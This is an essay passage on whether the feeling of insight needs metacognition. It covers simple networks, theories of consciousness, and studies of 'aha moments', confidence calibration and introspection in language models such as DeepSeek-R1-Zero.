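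The learning signal at the dots network's colour gate also distinguished networks that would later switch from those that would not, long before their behaviour changed and without any search or awareness. An early internal sign of a coming switch therefore does not show that the learner has noticed anything.

Powell and Redish (2016), in *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, recorded brain activity in rats as the rule for getting rewards changed. The rats first learned that the conditions had changed, then activity in their medial prefrontal cortex shifted towards a new strategy, and finally their behaviour changed. When the rats changed strategy of their own accord, this brain activity also shifted before their behaviour did.

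The change in behaviour cannot have caused brain activity that came before it. This order does not show, however, that the activity caused the change, because both could result from something earlier, such as the rats' learning about the new conditions. Interfering with the medial prefrontal cortex would give stronger evidence. Powell and Redish cite studies of brain damage that suggest animals need this region to change strategy, although such damage could also affect learning or attention.

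To explain the aha-experience, we need to know the order in which the feeling, the discovery and the switch occur, but these experiments measured knowledge or behaviour without measuring the feeling. Experimenters could use Rose's method of interrupting participants after a few fast responses, and ask whether something has just occurred to them, how it felt, and whether they had already noticed that they were getting faster. They could also add false premature responses, as Haider and Frensch did, for a randomly chosen half of the participants. If noticing one's own behaviour helps to produce the feeling, ahas should be more common in that half, and they should come after the false responses but before any drop in response times.

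## What theories of consciousness say about a switch without a monitor

If a sudden switch simply is the aha-experience, anything that switches in the same way has one too. The dots network suggests an argument against this claim:

1. A network with two inputs and one output can switch suddenly, after a variable delay and in only some runs.
2. Such a network feels nothing.
3. Switching in this way is therefore not the same as having the feeling.

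The conclusion follows from the premises. The simulations by Löwe and colleagues establish the first premise, but the second is an assumption, because the simulations could not show whether a network feels anything.

### Who would deny that the network feels nothing

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. Cleeremans (2011), who rejects the idea, explains that even a thermostat might then have very simple experiences. Integrated information theory, from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how a system's parts act on one another. According to *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, under this theory a thermostat and even a single light sensor have some consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this defies common sense, and Tononi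 replied that common sense is often wrong.

Tononi's reply is somewhat persuasive here, because the second premise rests mainly on intuition. But in the standard form of his theory, a network whose signals run only from input to output has no integrated information, and the dots network works this way on each trial.

Neither view supports the claim that the switch is the feeling. If the network has a faint experience because it carries information, it has that experience before it switches, and so do the 53 networks that never switched suddenly, so the experience cannot be the aha. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that the network has no aha-experience, which even Chalmers could accept.

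Someone who thinks that behaviour determines what a system feels might reject the weaker premise too. But a person who has an aha moment may also smile, tell somebody and remember it, while the network only answers more accurately.

One could also argue from people instead of machines. Many children in Siegler and Stern's arithmetic study switched to a shortcut before they could describe it. If they felt nothing when they switched, the switch cannot itself be the feeling of insight. This argument still has to assume that they felt nothing, since they may have felt something they did not report.

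Other researchers use the intuition about small networks to test theories of consciousness. Herzog (2007) points out that if synchronised firing were the essence of consciousness, three connected neurons firing together would be conscious. A thermostat amounts to a network of two neurons, one sensing the temperature and one controlling the heater. *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) later proposed a set of tests for theories. The article *Consciousness* summarises one of them, the small network argument: many theories imply that networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious, and adding a requirement for size or complexity afterwards is arbitrary.

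The dots network has three units. If researchers accept a theory partly because it denies consciousness to systems this small, they cannot use it as independent evidence that the network feels nothing.

### Three systems and a false alarm

To see what a monitor might add, imagine extending the dots network in two steps.

System A is the bare network, as Löwe and colleagues trained it.

In System B, a second network, the monitor, predicts how often the first will be right and compares this prediction with each outcome. Suppose the first network gets 60% of the hardest trials right, and the monitor has learned to predict this. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the errors are +0.4 and −0.6 respectively, and they average out to zero. When the colour gate opens and accuracy rises to 85%, the average error becomes 0.85 × 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.25. The monitor needs about 20 hard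 trials to distinguish this from a run of luck. As it learns to predict the new accuracy, the average error falls back towards zero.

The brief signal resembles the metacognitive prediction error in Dubey and colleagues' theory, except that it concerns accuracy instead of solving time. Nothing else in System B uses this signal.

System C, a reporting network, sends the same signal to parts that produce reports, store memories and make plans. It can print a message that its performance has suddenly improved, retrieve the trial on which this happened, and look for a similar shortcut in its next task.

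All three systems press the same keys in the dots task. If the switch were the feeling, all three would have an aha.

In the reverse case, a fault makes the monitor send its signal although accuracy has not changed, and System C reports an improvement that never happened. If the switch were itself the feeling of insight, System C could not have that feeling here, however closely its reports resembled those of a person who did.

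### Networks that bet on their own answers

Researchers have built working versions of the monitored network, including the pair of networks that learned to read digits and bet on the answers. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) describes three more, built to imitate experiments by Persaud and colleagues in which people bet high or low on each of their decisions. Persaud's team treated the bets as a measure of awareness, much as researchers do in studies of sequence learning.

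One experiment involved GY, a patient with blindsight. Under certain conditions, GY reports no visual awareness in part of the visual field, yet can often say where something appeared there. In the simulation, one network learned to reproduce patterns, and comparator units measured the difference between its input and its output. A second network learned to turn these differences into a high or low bet. The researchers added noise to the patterns to imitate faint stimuli.

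Their figures make it possible to calculate how often GY and the 15 simulated networks bet high after right and wrong answers:

| | Right answers | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 16% | 23% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, faint stimuli | 78.5% | 37% | 9% |
| Networks, clear stimuli | 80% | 63% | 23% |

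Pasquali and colleagues count a bet as advantageous if it is high after a right answer or low after a wrong one. The networks made advantageous bets on 66% of trials with clear stimuli but 48.5% with faint ones, which is about chance. The researchers conclude that the simulation closely matches GY's results.

But this measure depends heavily on how willing a network is to bet high. A network that always bet high, with no monitoring, would have made advantageous bets on about 80% of trials in both conditions. The measure also hides a difference between GY and the networks that the table shows. With faint stimuli, GY's bets were no guide to whether the answer was right, whereas the networks were four times as likely to bet high after a right answer as after a wrong one. The networks bet high less often with faint stimuli than with clear ones, but their bets distinguished right answers from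 wrong ones almost as well. Their d′, a standard measure of how well a system tells two cases apart, was about 1.0 with faint stimuli and 1.1 with clear ones.

Bets are also an unreliable measure of awareness in people. In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010), participants bet differently when the size of the bets changed, although the stimuli were just as visible. This was mainly because they changed how sure they needed to be before betting high.

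The second simulation comes closer to a general monitor. The second network first practised betting on random patterns. The researchers then erased what the first network had learned but kept the second network's connections. When the first network went on to learn which strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, the second could bet on those strings without further training, much as a person can judge her confidence in a new task. But even after long training, when the first network was right 98% of the time, the second bet low on about a third of the right answers.

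The third simulation imitated a card game in which some decks pay better than others. The second network learned how to bet directly from wins and losses. If this network learned slowly, the first network chose good decks well before the second one was betting sensibly. Pasquali and colleagues note that people could also learn to bet well in this game from feedback alone, without becoming aware of what they know.

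Like the digit-reading pair, these networks learned to use signals about their own accuracy. The researchers write that "it is obvious that none of the networks here are conscious". A bet is another output, and training shapes it just as it shapes the answer to the original task.

A network can bet without a separate monitor. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a single trained network that could choose a small, certain reward instead of risking a decision. It took the safe option more often on difficult trials, much as monkeys do. The bare dots network also contains information about confidence, because its output is more likely to be right when it is far from zero. An engineer could add a rule to bet high on those outputs, and few people would think that the rule had given the network a feeling.

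### How the theories differ

Mudrik (2025) reviews five kinds of theory of consciousness, and *The function(s) of consciousness* notes that researchers have no generally accepted way of choosing among the many on offer. Their implications for the three systems are therefore conditional. The table gives the most natural reading of four theories on whether each system would consciously experience its own improvement:

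| | A: bare network | B: monitored network | C: reporting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | No | Probably not | Only if it has thoughts about its own states |
| Global workspace | No | No | Yes, if enough of the system can use the signal |
| Radical plasticity | No | Not unless it has learned about its own states and cares about them | Same as B |
| Recurrent processing | No | Only if the signal takes part in the right feedback loops | Same as B |

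All four theories imply that the bare network has no such experience, but for different reasons. Only some of the reasons concern metacognition.

### Higher-order thoughts

According to the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner thinks, without inferring it, that she is in that state. Esser and colleagues explain that such a thought involves a reference to oneself and an attitude such as knowing or guessing, as in "I know that it is red". The bare network represents neither. The monitored network produces a number that rises when accuracy exceeds the prediction, but this number is not a thought about oneself. The reporting network might have such a thought, but printing a sentence containing "I" would not show that it did.

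On this theory, metacognition plays two roles in an aha experience. It supplies the content, for instance that the work went better than expected, and it makes that content conscious through a thought about being in that state. The commuter's brain may register that her drive was unexpectedly quick, which supplies the content, but she would feel no surprise until she also represented herself as surprised.

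The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has proposed a less demanding version. He agrees that experience always involves metacognition, but allows it to be subpersonal, meaning that a brain process can do the monitoring without the person thinking anything. *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2019) describes Lau's monitor as helping the brain to distinguish real perception from imagery or hallucination. System B has a subpersonal monitor, but that monitor tracks accuracy and could not tell a real orange cloud from an imagined one. System B therefore has a kind of metacognition, but not the kind that Lau considers essential.

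The false alarm raises a known difficulty for higher-order theories. If a thought about a state is enough for experience, a person could have the experience without the state. Ned Block objects that there would then be no first-order state for the thought to make conscious. It seems odd that someone could consciously experience red with no visual representation of red. The same possibility seems less odd for insight, since the half-asleep commuter who feels sure of a better route may be having an aha even if she has no route in mind.

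### The global workspace and ignition

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and unconsciously. They compete for access to a global workspace, which makes the winner's information available to the rest of the brain, including language, memory and planning. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it is available in this way. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed that this happens when a signal that is strong enough and receives attention suddenly activates a wide network of brain regions, an event they call ignition.

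The switch in the dots network shows that a network can change abruptly without anything like ignition. Ignition and the switch both involve a threshold and rapid growth, but ignition is a burst of activity that makes one piece of information available for a moment, while the opening of the colour gate is a lasting change in how the network responds. This change takes many trials and makes information about colour available to a single output.

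Esser and colleagues suggest that the brain activity recorded shortly before people's response times drop may reflect ignition, but it could equally reflect a decision to use what they already knew.

In System B, the monitor's signal stays in one place and so remains unconscious. Esser and colleagues take the same view of self-monitoring in people, but think a conflict between expected and actual performance has a good chance of entering the workspace. In System C, the signal reaches reports, memory and planning, so it at least roughly meets the theory's condition. If the false alarm spread equally widely, it would be conscious too.

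It is unclear how widely a signal has to spread. Three small modules are not much like a brain, but the small network argument makes it awkward to require more modules without giving a reason. Workspace theorists also study small models. In *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) used what they call a highly simplified network to investigate why people overlook obvious but irrelevant things. If such a model reproduces ignition, defenders of the theory need to explain why it is not conscious.

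It is also unclear which kind of consciousness the theory explains. Cleeremans and colleagues say that researchers do not usually treat it as a theory of phenomenal experience, although it links such experience to global availability. Esser and colleagues present it as a theory on which consciousness consists only of global availability. A critic who thinks consciousness requires something more could accept that System C has access to the fact that it has improved, but still deny that improving feels like anything to it.

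### Knowing and caring

According to Cleeremans's radical plasticity thesis, a system has experiences if and only if it has learned about its own representations in a way that has given them value for it. A thermostat responds to temperature but does not know that it does so or care whether the room is hot or cold.

Cleeremans argues that a system can learn a great deal without knowing that it has learned it, and his example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. Hinton trained it on facts about an Italian and an English family, such as who was married to whom. Some of its internal units came to respond to nationality, although nothing in the input stated anyone's nationality. The network used this information to answer questions, but no other part of it could inspect or use the information. Cleeremans, borrowing a distinction from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, calls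 this knowledge in the system but not knowledge for the system.

The thesis also applies to the dots network's "silent knowledge". Cleeremans argues that information stored in connection weights can never be directly conscious, because only active patterns can be. On this view, the colour weight could not be conscious, however large it was. Once the gate opens, an orange cloud produces an active colour signal that affects the output, but the network still does not represent this signal as its own.

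Workspace theory and radical plasticity disagree most clearly about System C. Cleeremans imagines a talking thermostat that constantly announces the temperature and its own decisions, and denies that it is conscious, because the reporting is "a mere additional process tacked on". On his account, a signal that reaches report, memory and planning would not be enough either. The system would also have to learn about its own states by itself and come to prefer some to others.

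Cleeremans and colleagues later added that consciousness depends on enough processing power to simulate some of one's own workings, constant learning to predict future states, and a rich social life. None of the three systems has a social life, which Cleeremans and colleagues think matters because people learn to model their own minds partly by trying to work out what is going on in the minds of others.

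The requirement that a system care fits the aha-experience well, since pleasure and relief make sense only if success matters to the solver. But it is unclear what caring means. If it means having a goal that training pursues, the dots network already counts as caring about being right, because training reduces its errors. If it means minding how things turn out, caring seems to include feeling, and the thesis would explain experience by appealing to experience. Cleeremans seems to mean something in between, such as a camera that records the colours it encounters and gradually comes to like some more than others, but it is again unclear whether this liking includes feeling.

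The thesis also suggests that a new strategy is most likely to be conscious when its representation is strong enough to affect behaviour but not yet reliable. Weaker representations have little effect and are hard to detect, while very strong ones guide behaviour automatically and no longer need attention. The commuter would then be most aware of taking the lane in the first few days and might hardly notice it after a year. This explains why awareness of a strategy fades, but not why it should begin suddenly. Cleeremans interprets even the slow improvement in the digit-reading pair's bets as a shift from unconscious to conscious processing. Workspace theory explains a sudden beginning more naturally, because it treats ignition as all-or-none.

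### Theories without self-representation

First-order theories hold that a person can have an experience without representing herself as having it. In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, a sensation becomes conscious when signals that have travelled forward through the brain's sensory areas feed back to earlier ones. On this theory, the bare network lacks experience because its signals travel only one way during a trial, not because it lacks a monitor.

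Suppose an engineer added suitable feedback loops between the bare network's colour input and its output. Anyone who thinks such loops are enough for experience would have to say that the network now experiences orange and purple. But it might still not have an aha experience when it switches, because seeing orange is different from feeling that one has found something out. Even a first-order theorist may think the aha experience requires a monitor, whose signal would have to take part in feedback loops of its own.

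Doerig and colleagues' tests include an argument against theories of this kind. Networks with and without feedback can both approximate any relation between inputs and outputs, so in principle an engineer could replace a network that has feedback with one that has none and behaves identically. If only the network with feedback is conscious, no experiment that measures responses alone could detect the difference. But if Lamme's theory is true, the same example shows that two systems can switch identically while only one of them feels anything.

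In Cleeremans's summary, the illusionist philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that experience is a kind of information processing, and that the idea that it is anything more is a harmless illusion. The contents of experience are whatever representations come to dominate processing, which Dennett calls "fame in the brain". On this view, once we know everything System C can do, there is no further fact about whether it really feels its improvement. It would come closer to having an aha experience than the bare network, and a richer system would come closer still.

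Biological theories tie experience to a living body and the emotions that help to regulate it. On a strict version, none of the three systems feels anything, with or without a monitor, so comparing them would provide no evidence about whether the feeling of insight needs metacognition.

### Infants and animals

If every experience required metacognitive awareness, newborn babies and many animals might have no experiences. A newborn can hardly think "I am in pain", yet most people are more confident that newborns feel pain than in any theory that implies otherwise.

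One reply is that animals and young children have more metacognition than critics assume. *Mirror-induced origination process of human self-consciousness* describes an experiment in which food lay in one of four opaque tubes. When children, chimpanzees and orangutans had not seen where the experimenter put the food, they preferred to look before choosing. They may have known that they did not know where it was. But an animal that searches until it sees food would also look first, without representing its own ignorance. Results from apes and older children also cannot settle what newborns or fish can do.

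Another reply, from Cleeremans and colleagues, is that the brain's descriptions of its own activity need not be conscious, conceptual or available to the whole brain. A newborn's brain could form such descriptions without the newborn having any thoughts about itself.

A weaker requirement, however, is easier for a small network to meet. The second-order networks of Pasquali and colleagues already represent something about the accuracy of another network. If an unconscious monitor is enough for experience, these networks have experiences, unless we add a condition that excludes them. Cleeremans adds the conditions of learning and caring. The later requirement of a rich social life brings back the original problem, because it excludes animals that live mostly alone.

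A third option is to require metacognitive awareness only for the aha-experience. A newborn could then feel pain and see colours without metacognition, but not have ahas yet. This is much easier to accept, since few people have strong intuitions about whether newborns have ahas. This option leaves open whether Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan had one when he reached for the box, but the tube experiment gives some reason to think that chimpanzees can monitor what they know.

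### Whether the monitor must itself be conscious

*Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) summarises Rosenthal's theory as the claim that people are conscious because they are conscious of being conscious. Taken literally, this leads to an infinite regress. If a woman consciously sees a red door only because she is conscious of seeing it, her consciousness of seeing it must depend on a further consciousness, and so on.

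The usual reply is that the higher-order thought does not have to be conscious. It makes another state conscious, but becomes conscious itself only if the person has a further thought about it, so the series can stop after one step. Pasquali and colleagues similarly assume that simple second-order representations are unconscious unless the system builds further ones on top of them.

This reply raises another question, which Cleeremans considers in the 2011 article. If an ordinary representation is not conscious in itself, why should adding a second unconscious one make a difference? Cleeremans answers that the second representation informs the system about its own states, which is the basis of experience, provided that the system has learned it and cares. That ends the regress, but the explanation then depends mostly on caring, because a thermostat that kept an unconscious record of its own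 settings would not obviously be any closer to feeling warm.

Löwe and colleagues wrote that machines lack metacognitive *awareness*, which is conscious by definition. If all consciousness required such awareness, the regress would return, because each state of awareness would require another. The regress doesn't arise if only the aha-experience requires it, because a solver may need to be conscious of her own progress to have an aha-experience without also needing to be conscious of that awareness.

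### Any experience, or this one

The claim that metacognition is necessary for experience in general is much stronger than the claim that it is necessary for aha experiences. *Effects of ketamine on brain function during metacognition of episodic memory* describes four kinds of consciousness, which help to separate the two claims. These are phenomenal consciousness, access consciousness, self-consciousness, and monitoring consciousness, which concerns metacognition. The paper traces the stronger claim to an intuition that a state cannot be conscious if the person who has it cannot reflect on it. First-order theorists do not share this intuition.

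They can still accept the weaker claim. Thirst carries information about the state of a person's body, so she could not feel it if nothing in her tracked that state, although she could still see a red door. Similarly, if an aha carries information about her own understanding, such as "now I get it", then something in her must track her understanding. This holds whether Rosenthal, Dehaene or Lamme is right about what makes the resulting state conscious.

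The assumption about content is the weak point. Someone who solves the riddle about the man who jumps from a plane without a parachute may be surprised that the plane was on the ground, not that she solved the riddle. If such an experience counts as an aha, a first-order theorist could say that it needs no metacognition.

Certainty and suddenness are harder to treat this way because they seem to be about the solver's own thinking. But she might be certain that the plane was on the ground by believing it firmly, without representing how firmly she believes it. The case for requiring metacognition is strongest for aha experiences that are partly about the change in the person's own understanding, which people describe by saying that something suddenly clicked.

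Experiments could help separate the general requirement from the specific one. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, researchers who test higher-order theories often measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people judge whether their own decisions were correct. The ketamine article notes that the statistic meta-d′ can measure this sensitivity separately from a person's general tendency to feel confident, while the share of advantageous bets cannot.

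Suppose a drug or a distracting task greatly reduced this sensitivity, but people still saw, heard and felt pain as vividly as before. That would count against the view that experience in general depends on this form of metacognition. If they also had fewer aha experiences, even though they solved problems just as quickly, that would suggest that aha experiences depend on it.

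## Language models that appear to have aha moments

A large language model learns to predict text and can then write answers to questions. Unlike the dots network, it can also write that it has just had an aha moment. The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the company DeepSeek trained on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate version of the model working on an equation with nested square roots. Partway through, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation.

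The new attempt began by squaring both sides, as the first had. The passage that Guo and colleagues print ends before the answer, so it does not show whether the restart brought a new idea. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the DeepSeek team toned down descriptions that made the model sound human after peer review. In the published article, the team still calls the episode an aha moment for the model and for the researchers who saw it.

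People now use "aha moment" for several kinds of event. A model can improve abruptly during training, as the dots network did. It can change its approach partway through an answer, as a person might while solving a puzzle. Or it can write words that express surprise or realisation, such as "aha" and "wait". Any of these can happen without the others. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) uses the term "aha models" even more loosely, for models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero.

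### Gradual training and a sudden rise in "wait"

R1-Zero began as a base model, which means a model trained only to continue text. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For each question, the procedure generated 16 answers, scored them, and made the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. The size of the adjustment depended on

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

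If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Guo and colleagues rewarded the model for correct results and for using the required layout, but not for reconsidering or for writing "wait". Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

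Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek say that a sudden increase in the word "wait" marked the aha moment. By their count, the word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), and they report that accuracy and answer length both jumped as a result. At least one abrupt gain therefore came from a change they made, and longer answers have room for more of every word, including "wait". A wider set of reflective words, including "mistake" and "check", became more frequent only gradually.

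Longer answers do not always reflect better reasoning either. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that a common form of this training rule divides each answer's effect by its length. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens then gets half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000, which can push a model towards long wrong answers.

Two similar projects found no sudden change. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports reflection and verification by the tenth training step, followed by a steady rise in reflective words, and concludes that training probably has no distinct aha moment. *SRPO* (2025) reports little reflection at first and then a gradual increase. But these results combine many problems, and averages can hide abrupt changes, as they did for people learning the colour rule in Gaschler and colleagues' experiments. A model might suddenly begin to solve one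 kind of problem while its overall record improved smoothly.

### "Aha" before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which R1-Zero was trained. It already wrote "Aha!" when applying a trigonometric identity. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\*", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking". The model was not in a conversation, so it was presumably imitating a kind of text it had learned from. Such passages therefore appeared before reinforcement learning, which made them more frequent.

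*From Emergence to Control* (2025) also concludes that self-reflection develops during the original training on text and is not unique to reinforcement learning. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found reflective phrases in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, before reinforcement learning. Of its answers containing such phrases, 20.2% were correct, compared with 19.0% and 18.7% for two other models. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained reflection. However, these comparisons could hide a benefit of reflection if models reflect more on harder problems.

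### A formal definition of an aha moment

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested changes of approach much more thoroughly. They saved copies of each model during training, called checkpoints, and gave every checkpoint the same problems. In their definition, an aha moment occurs for a particular problem at checkpoint k if three conditions hold:

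1. P_i(correct) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint i
2. P_i(shift) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint i
3. P_k(correct | shift) − P_k(correct) > δ₃

The definition requires that, earlier in training, the model failed at the problem and rarely changed its approach partway through an answer. It also requires that answers in which the model does change approach are now right more often than its answers in general. The δs are thresholds that the researchers can make stricter or looser. The definition doesn't require the model to feel anything.

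An answer counted as a shift only if it contained both a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and a real change of method. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the method had changed. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 18 of 20 test answers, although any two human raters agreed only about 70% of the time. This procedure cannot detect a change of method that occurs without such a cue.

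The researchers collected more than a million answers. The tasks were cryptic crosswords, the 500 mathematics problems of a test called MATH-500, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles to free a trapped car. The models came from two families, Qwen and Llama, and had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Overall, 6.31% of answers contained a shift:

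| Model and task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Aha moments that met the formal definition were even rarer. When the smallest model was tested on mathematics with the most variable sampling, 92 of 16,000 problem-checkpoint pairs qualified under the thresholds the researchers selected.

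d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are generally harmful and are symptoms of unstable reasoning. Their headline comparison for the smallest model, 2.6% accuracy with a shift against 16.4% without, is misleading. More than 80% of its shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without one. The separate figures for mathematics are better evidence, but models may also change approach more often on problems they find hard. When the researchers compared answers to the same problem, the gap for Qwen 7B shrank from 38 percentage points to 8, and the gap for Llama from 18 to 5.

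Even the remaining gap doesn't show that changing approach does harm. A model may be more likely to change its approach when the first one is failing, just as people are more likely to see a doctor when they are ill. The test conditions may also have made shifts look worse, because the instructions for mathematics limited answers to 750 tokens, which left a model that started again less room to finish.

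This limit matters for a further test on DeepSeek-R1, in which answers with a shift were right about 20% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. Guo and colleagues report that R1 solves 97.3% of the same problems, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro probably restricted it to far shorter responses than it normally writes. They also give inconsistent figures for how often it shifted, at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another.

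The printed examples also raise doubts about the formal aha moments. The researchers sampled eight answers per problem at each checkpoint, and in each of the five mathematical examples, only one of the eight contained a shift. That answer was scored as right and the other seven as wrong, so the supposed gain of 87.5 points rests on a single answer. Two of the five answers cannot be right as printed, because one gives −1/27 for a sum of absolute values and the other gives −1/8 for a sum of two positive numbers. These may be misprints, or the scoring may have accepted some wrong answers.

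In the crosswords, the model had instructions to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so not every shift was spontaneous. The instructions also included a solved clue, "Shoe liner at home on fish", with a mistake and its correction. One of the printed aha moments is the model's answer to that same clue, with the mistake and correction copied almost word for word.

The study is still good evidence that announced changes of approach were uncommon in these small models and were not a reliable sign of success. The findings may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026, because those models have had far more training and can usually reason at much greater length.

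*Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks how probable the answer becomes as a model reasons, which is closer to the psychologists' studies of warmth. The probability often jumps, and many uses of "wait" occur near the jump. Before the jump, the word tends to introduce a new line of thought, and afterwards it tends to introduce a check of a solution already found. Researchers can therefore measure a sudden change without relying on the model's words, but the word "wait" alone does not show when the change happened.

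### Prompting a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried to produce reconsideration deliberately. After a model had answered, they asked it again and added: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong.

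The researchers connect this gain to uncertainty, which they measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, H is 0.69. If it gives one 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06. The average of H over an answer measures how uncertain the model was about what to write.

The gain of 8.41 points covers all the answers, not only the uncertain ones. In a somewhat larger set of runs, accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1% in the most uncertain fifth of answers and from 35.9% to 41.8% in the rest. Reconsideration therefore helped most where the model was uncertain, but an answer that goes badly by chance may be both uncertain and wrong, and a second attempt would then tend to be better even without the added sentence. The benefit also varied across models and tasks. Qwen 7B gained 6 points on mathematics,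 Llama lost 4, and the smallest model gained less than half a point on crosswords.

The experimenters, rather than the models, calculated the uncertainty and prompted the second attempt. In mathematics, the smallest model was less likely to change approach on its own when its entropy was high. Its output probabilities contained information about how reliable its answer was, much as the size of the dots network's output does, but the model did not use this information to decide when to reconsider.

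### Predicting success and reporting uncertainty

Löwe and colleagues remark that machines lack metacognitive awareness. This claim is harder to assess for language models than for the dots network, because language models can answer questions about their own chances of success.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from the wrong ones, from calibration. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity.

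Models have given well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions, and researchers have trained them to predict, before seeing the options, whether they will know the answer. But the results vary with the task and the method. A model's output probabilities measure something different from the confidence it states in words, which is usually too high. Training on human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the system that scored its answers favoured confident ones.

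*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made them worse at judging whether they were right. In other studies, some commercial models were better than people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on particular tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, but these studies often used fewer than 50 examples.

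A model can also predict its success without representing anything about itself, by judging how hard a question is. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared models with one another and found that one model's estimates of difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. The estimates may therefore concern only the questions, as Ana's forecast might have concerned only the anagram. The paper also cites a contrary result by Binder and colleagues, in which specially trained models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could. That suggests some knowledge specific to the model, but predicting its own behaviour is different from predicting whether it will be right.

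In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. They found that the trained confidence reflected two distinct signals. They suggest that such training may not give models a general ability to notice their confident errors. This matters for insight because people who have a false insight are also confident and wrong.

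These experiments are the best evidence that language models can have a metacognitive monitor. The monitor is unreliable, and in many cases it may track the question more than the model itself. The prediction error theory of the aha-experience also requires a forecast of progress. Researchers could look for one by periodically asking a model how much more work it expects to do, then checking whether it expresses surprise when it finishes early. They would also need to find the forecast inside the network, because asking about it might create it.

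### Detecting changes in internal states

Other experiments test whether a model can report on what is happening inside it. In concept injection, researchers add a pattern associated with some concept to a model's internal activity, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Because they know what they added, they can check whether the report matches it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method and found that models can answer questions about their own internal states correctly in some circumstances. It also warns that models may make up claims about their mental states, and that injection creates conditions unlike those of normal use.

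In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a model while it processed earlier text, removed the injection, and then asked the model about it. When they asked a simple question, the model had a 0.3% probability of answering yes after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, the probability after an injection rose to 39.9%, while that of a false yes rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So the model had retained information about the injection that the simple question hardly revealed. It still missed most injections, and the paper does not claim to show second-order metacognitive monitoring.

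A model can also answer yes for a trivial reason. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that injecting a concept into Llama 8B made it more inclined to answer yes to any question, which fully explained its apparent success at detecting injections. They then asked questions where this bias could not help. The model could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy (chance was 10%), and which of two injections was stronger with 83% accuracy (chance was 50%). It could do this only when the injection was in the network's early layers, and its performance fell to chance with later injections.

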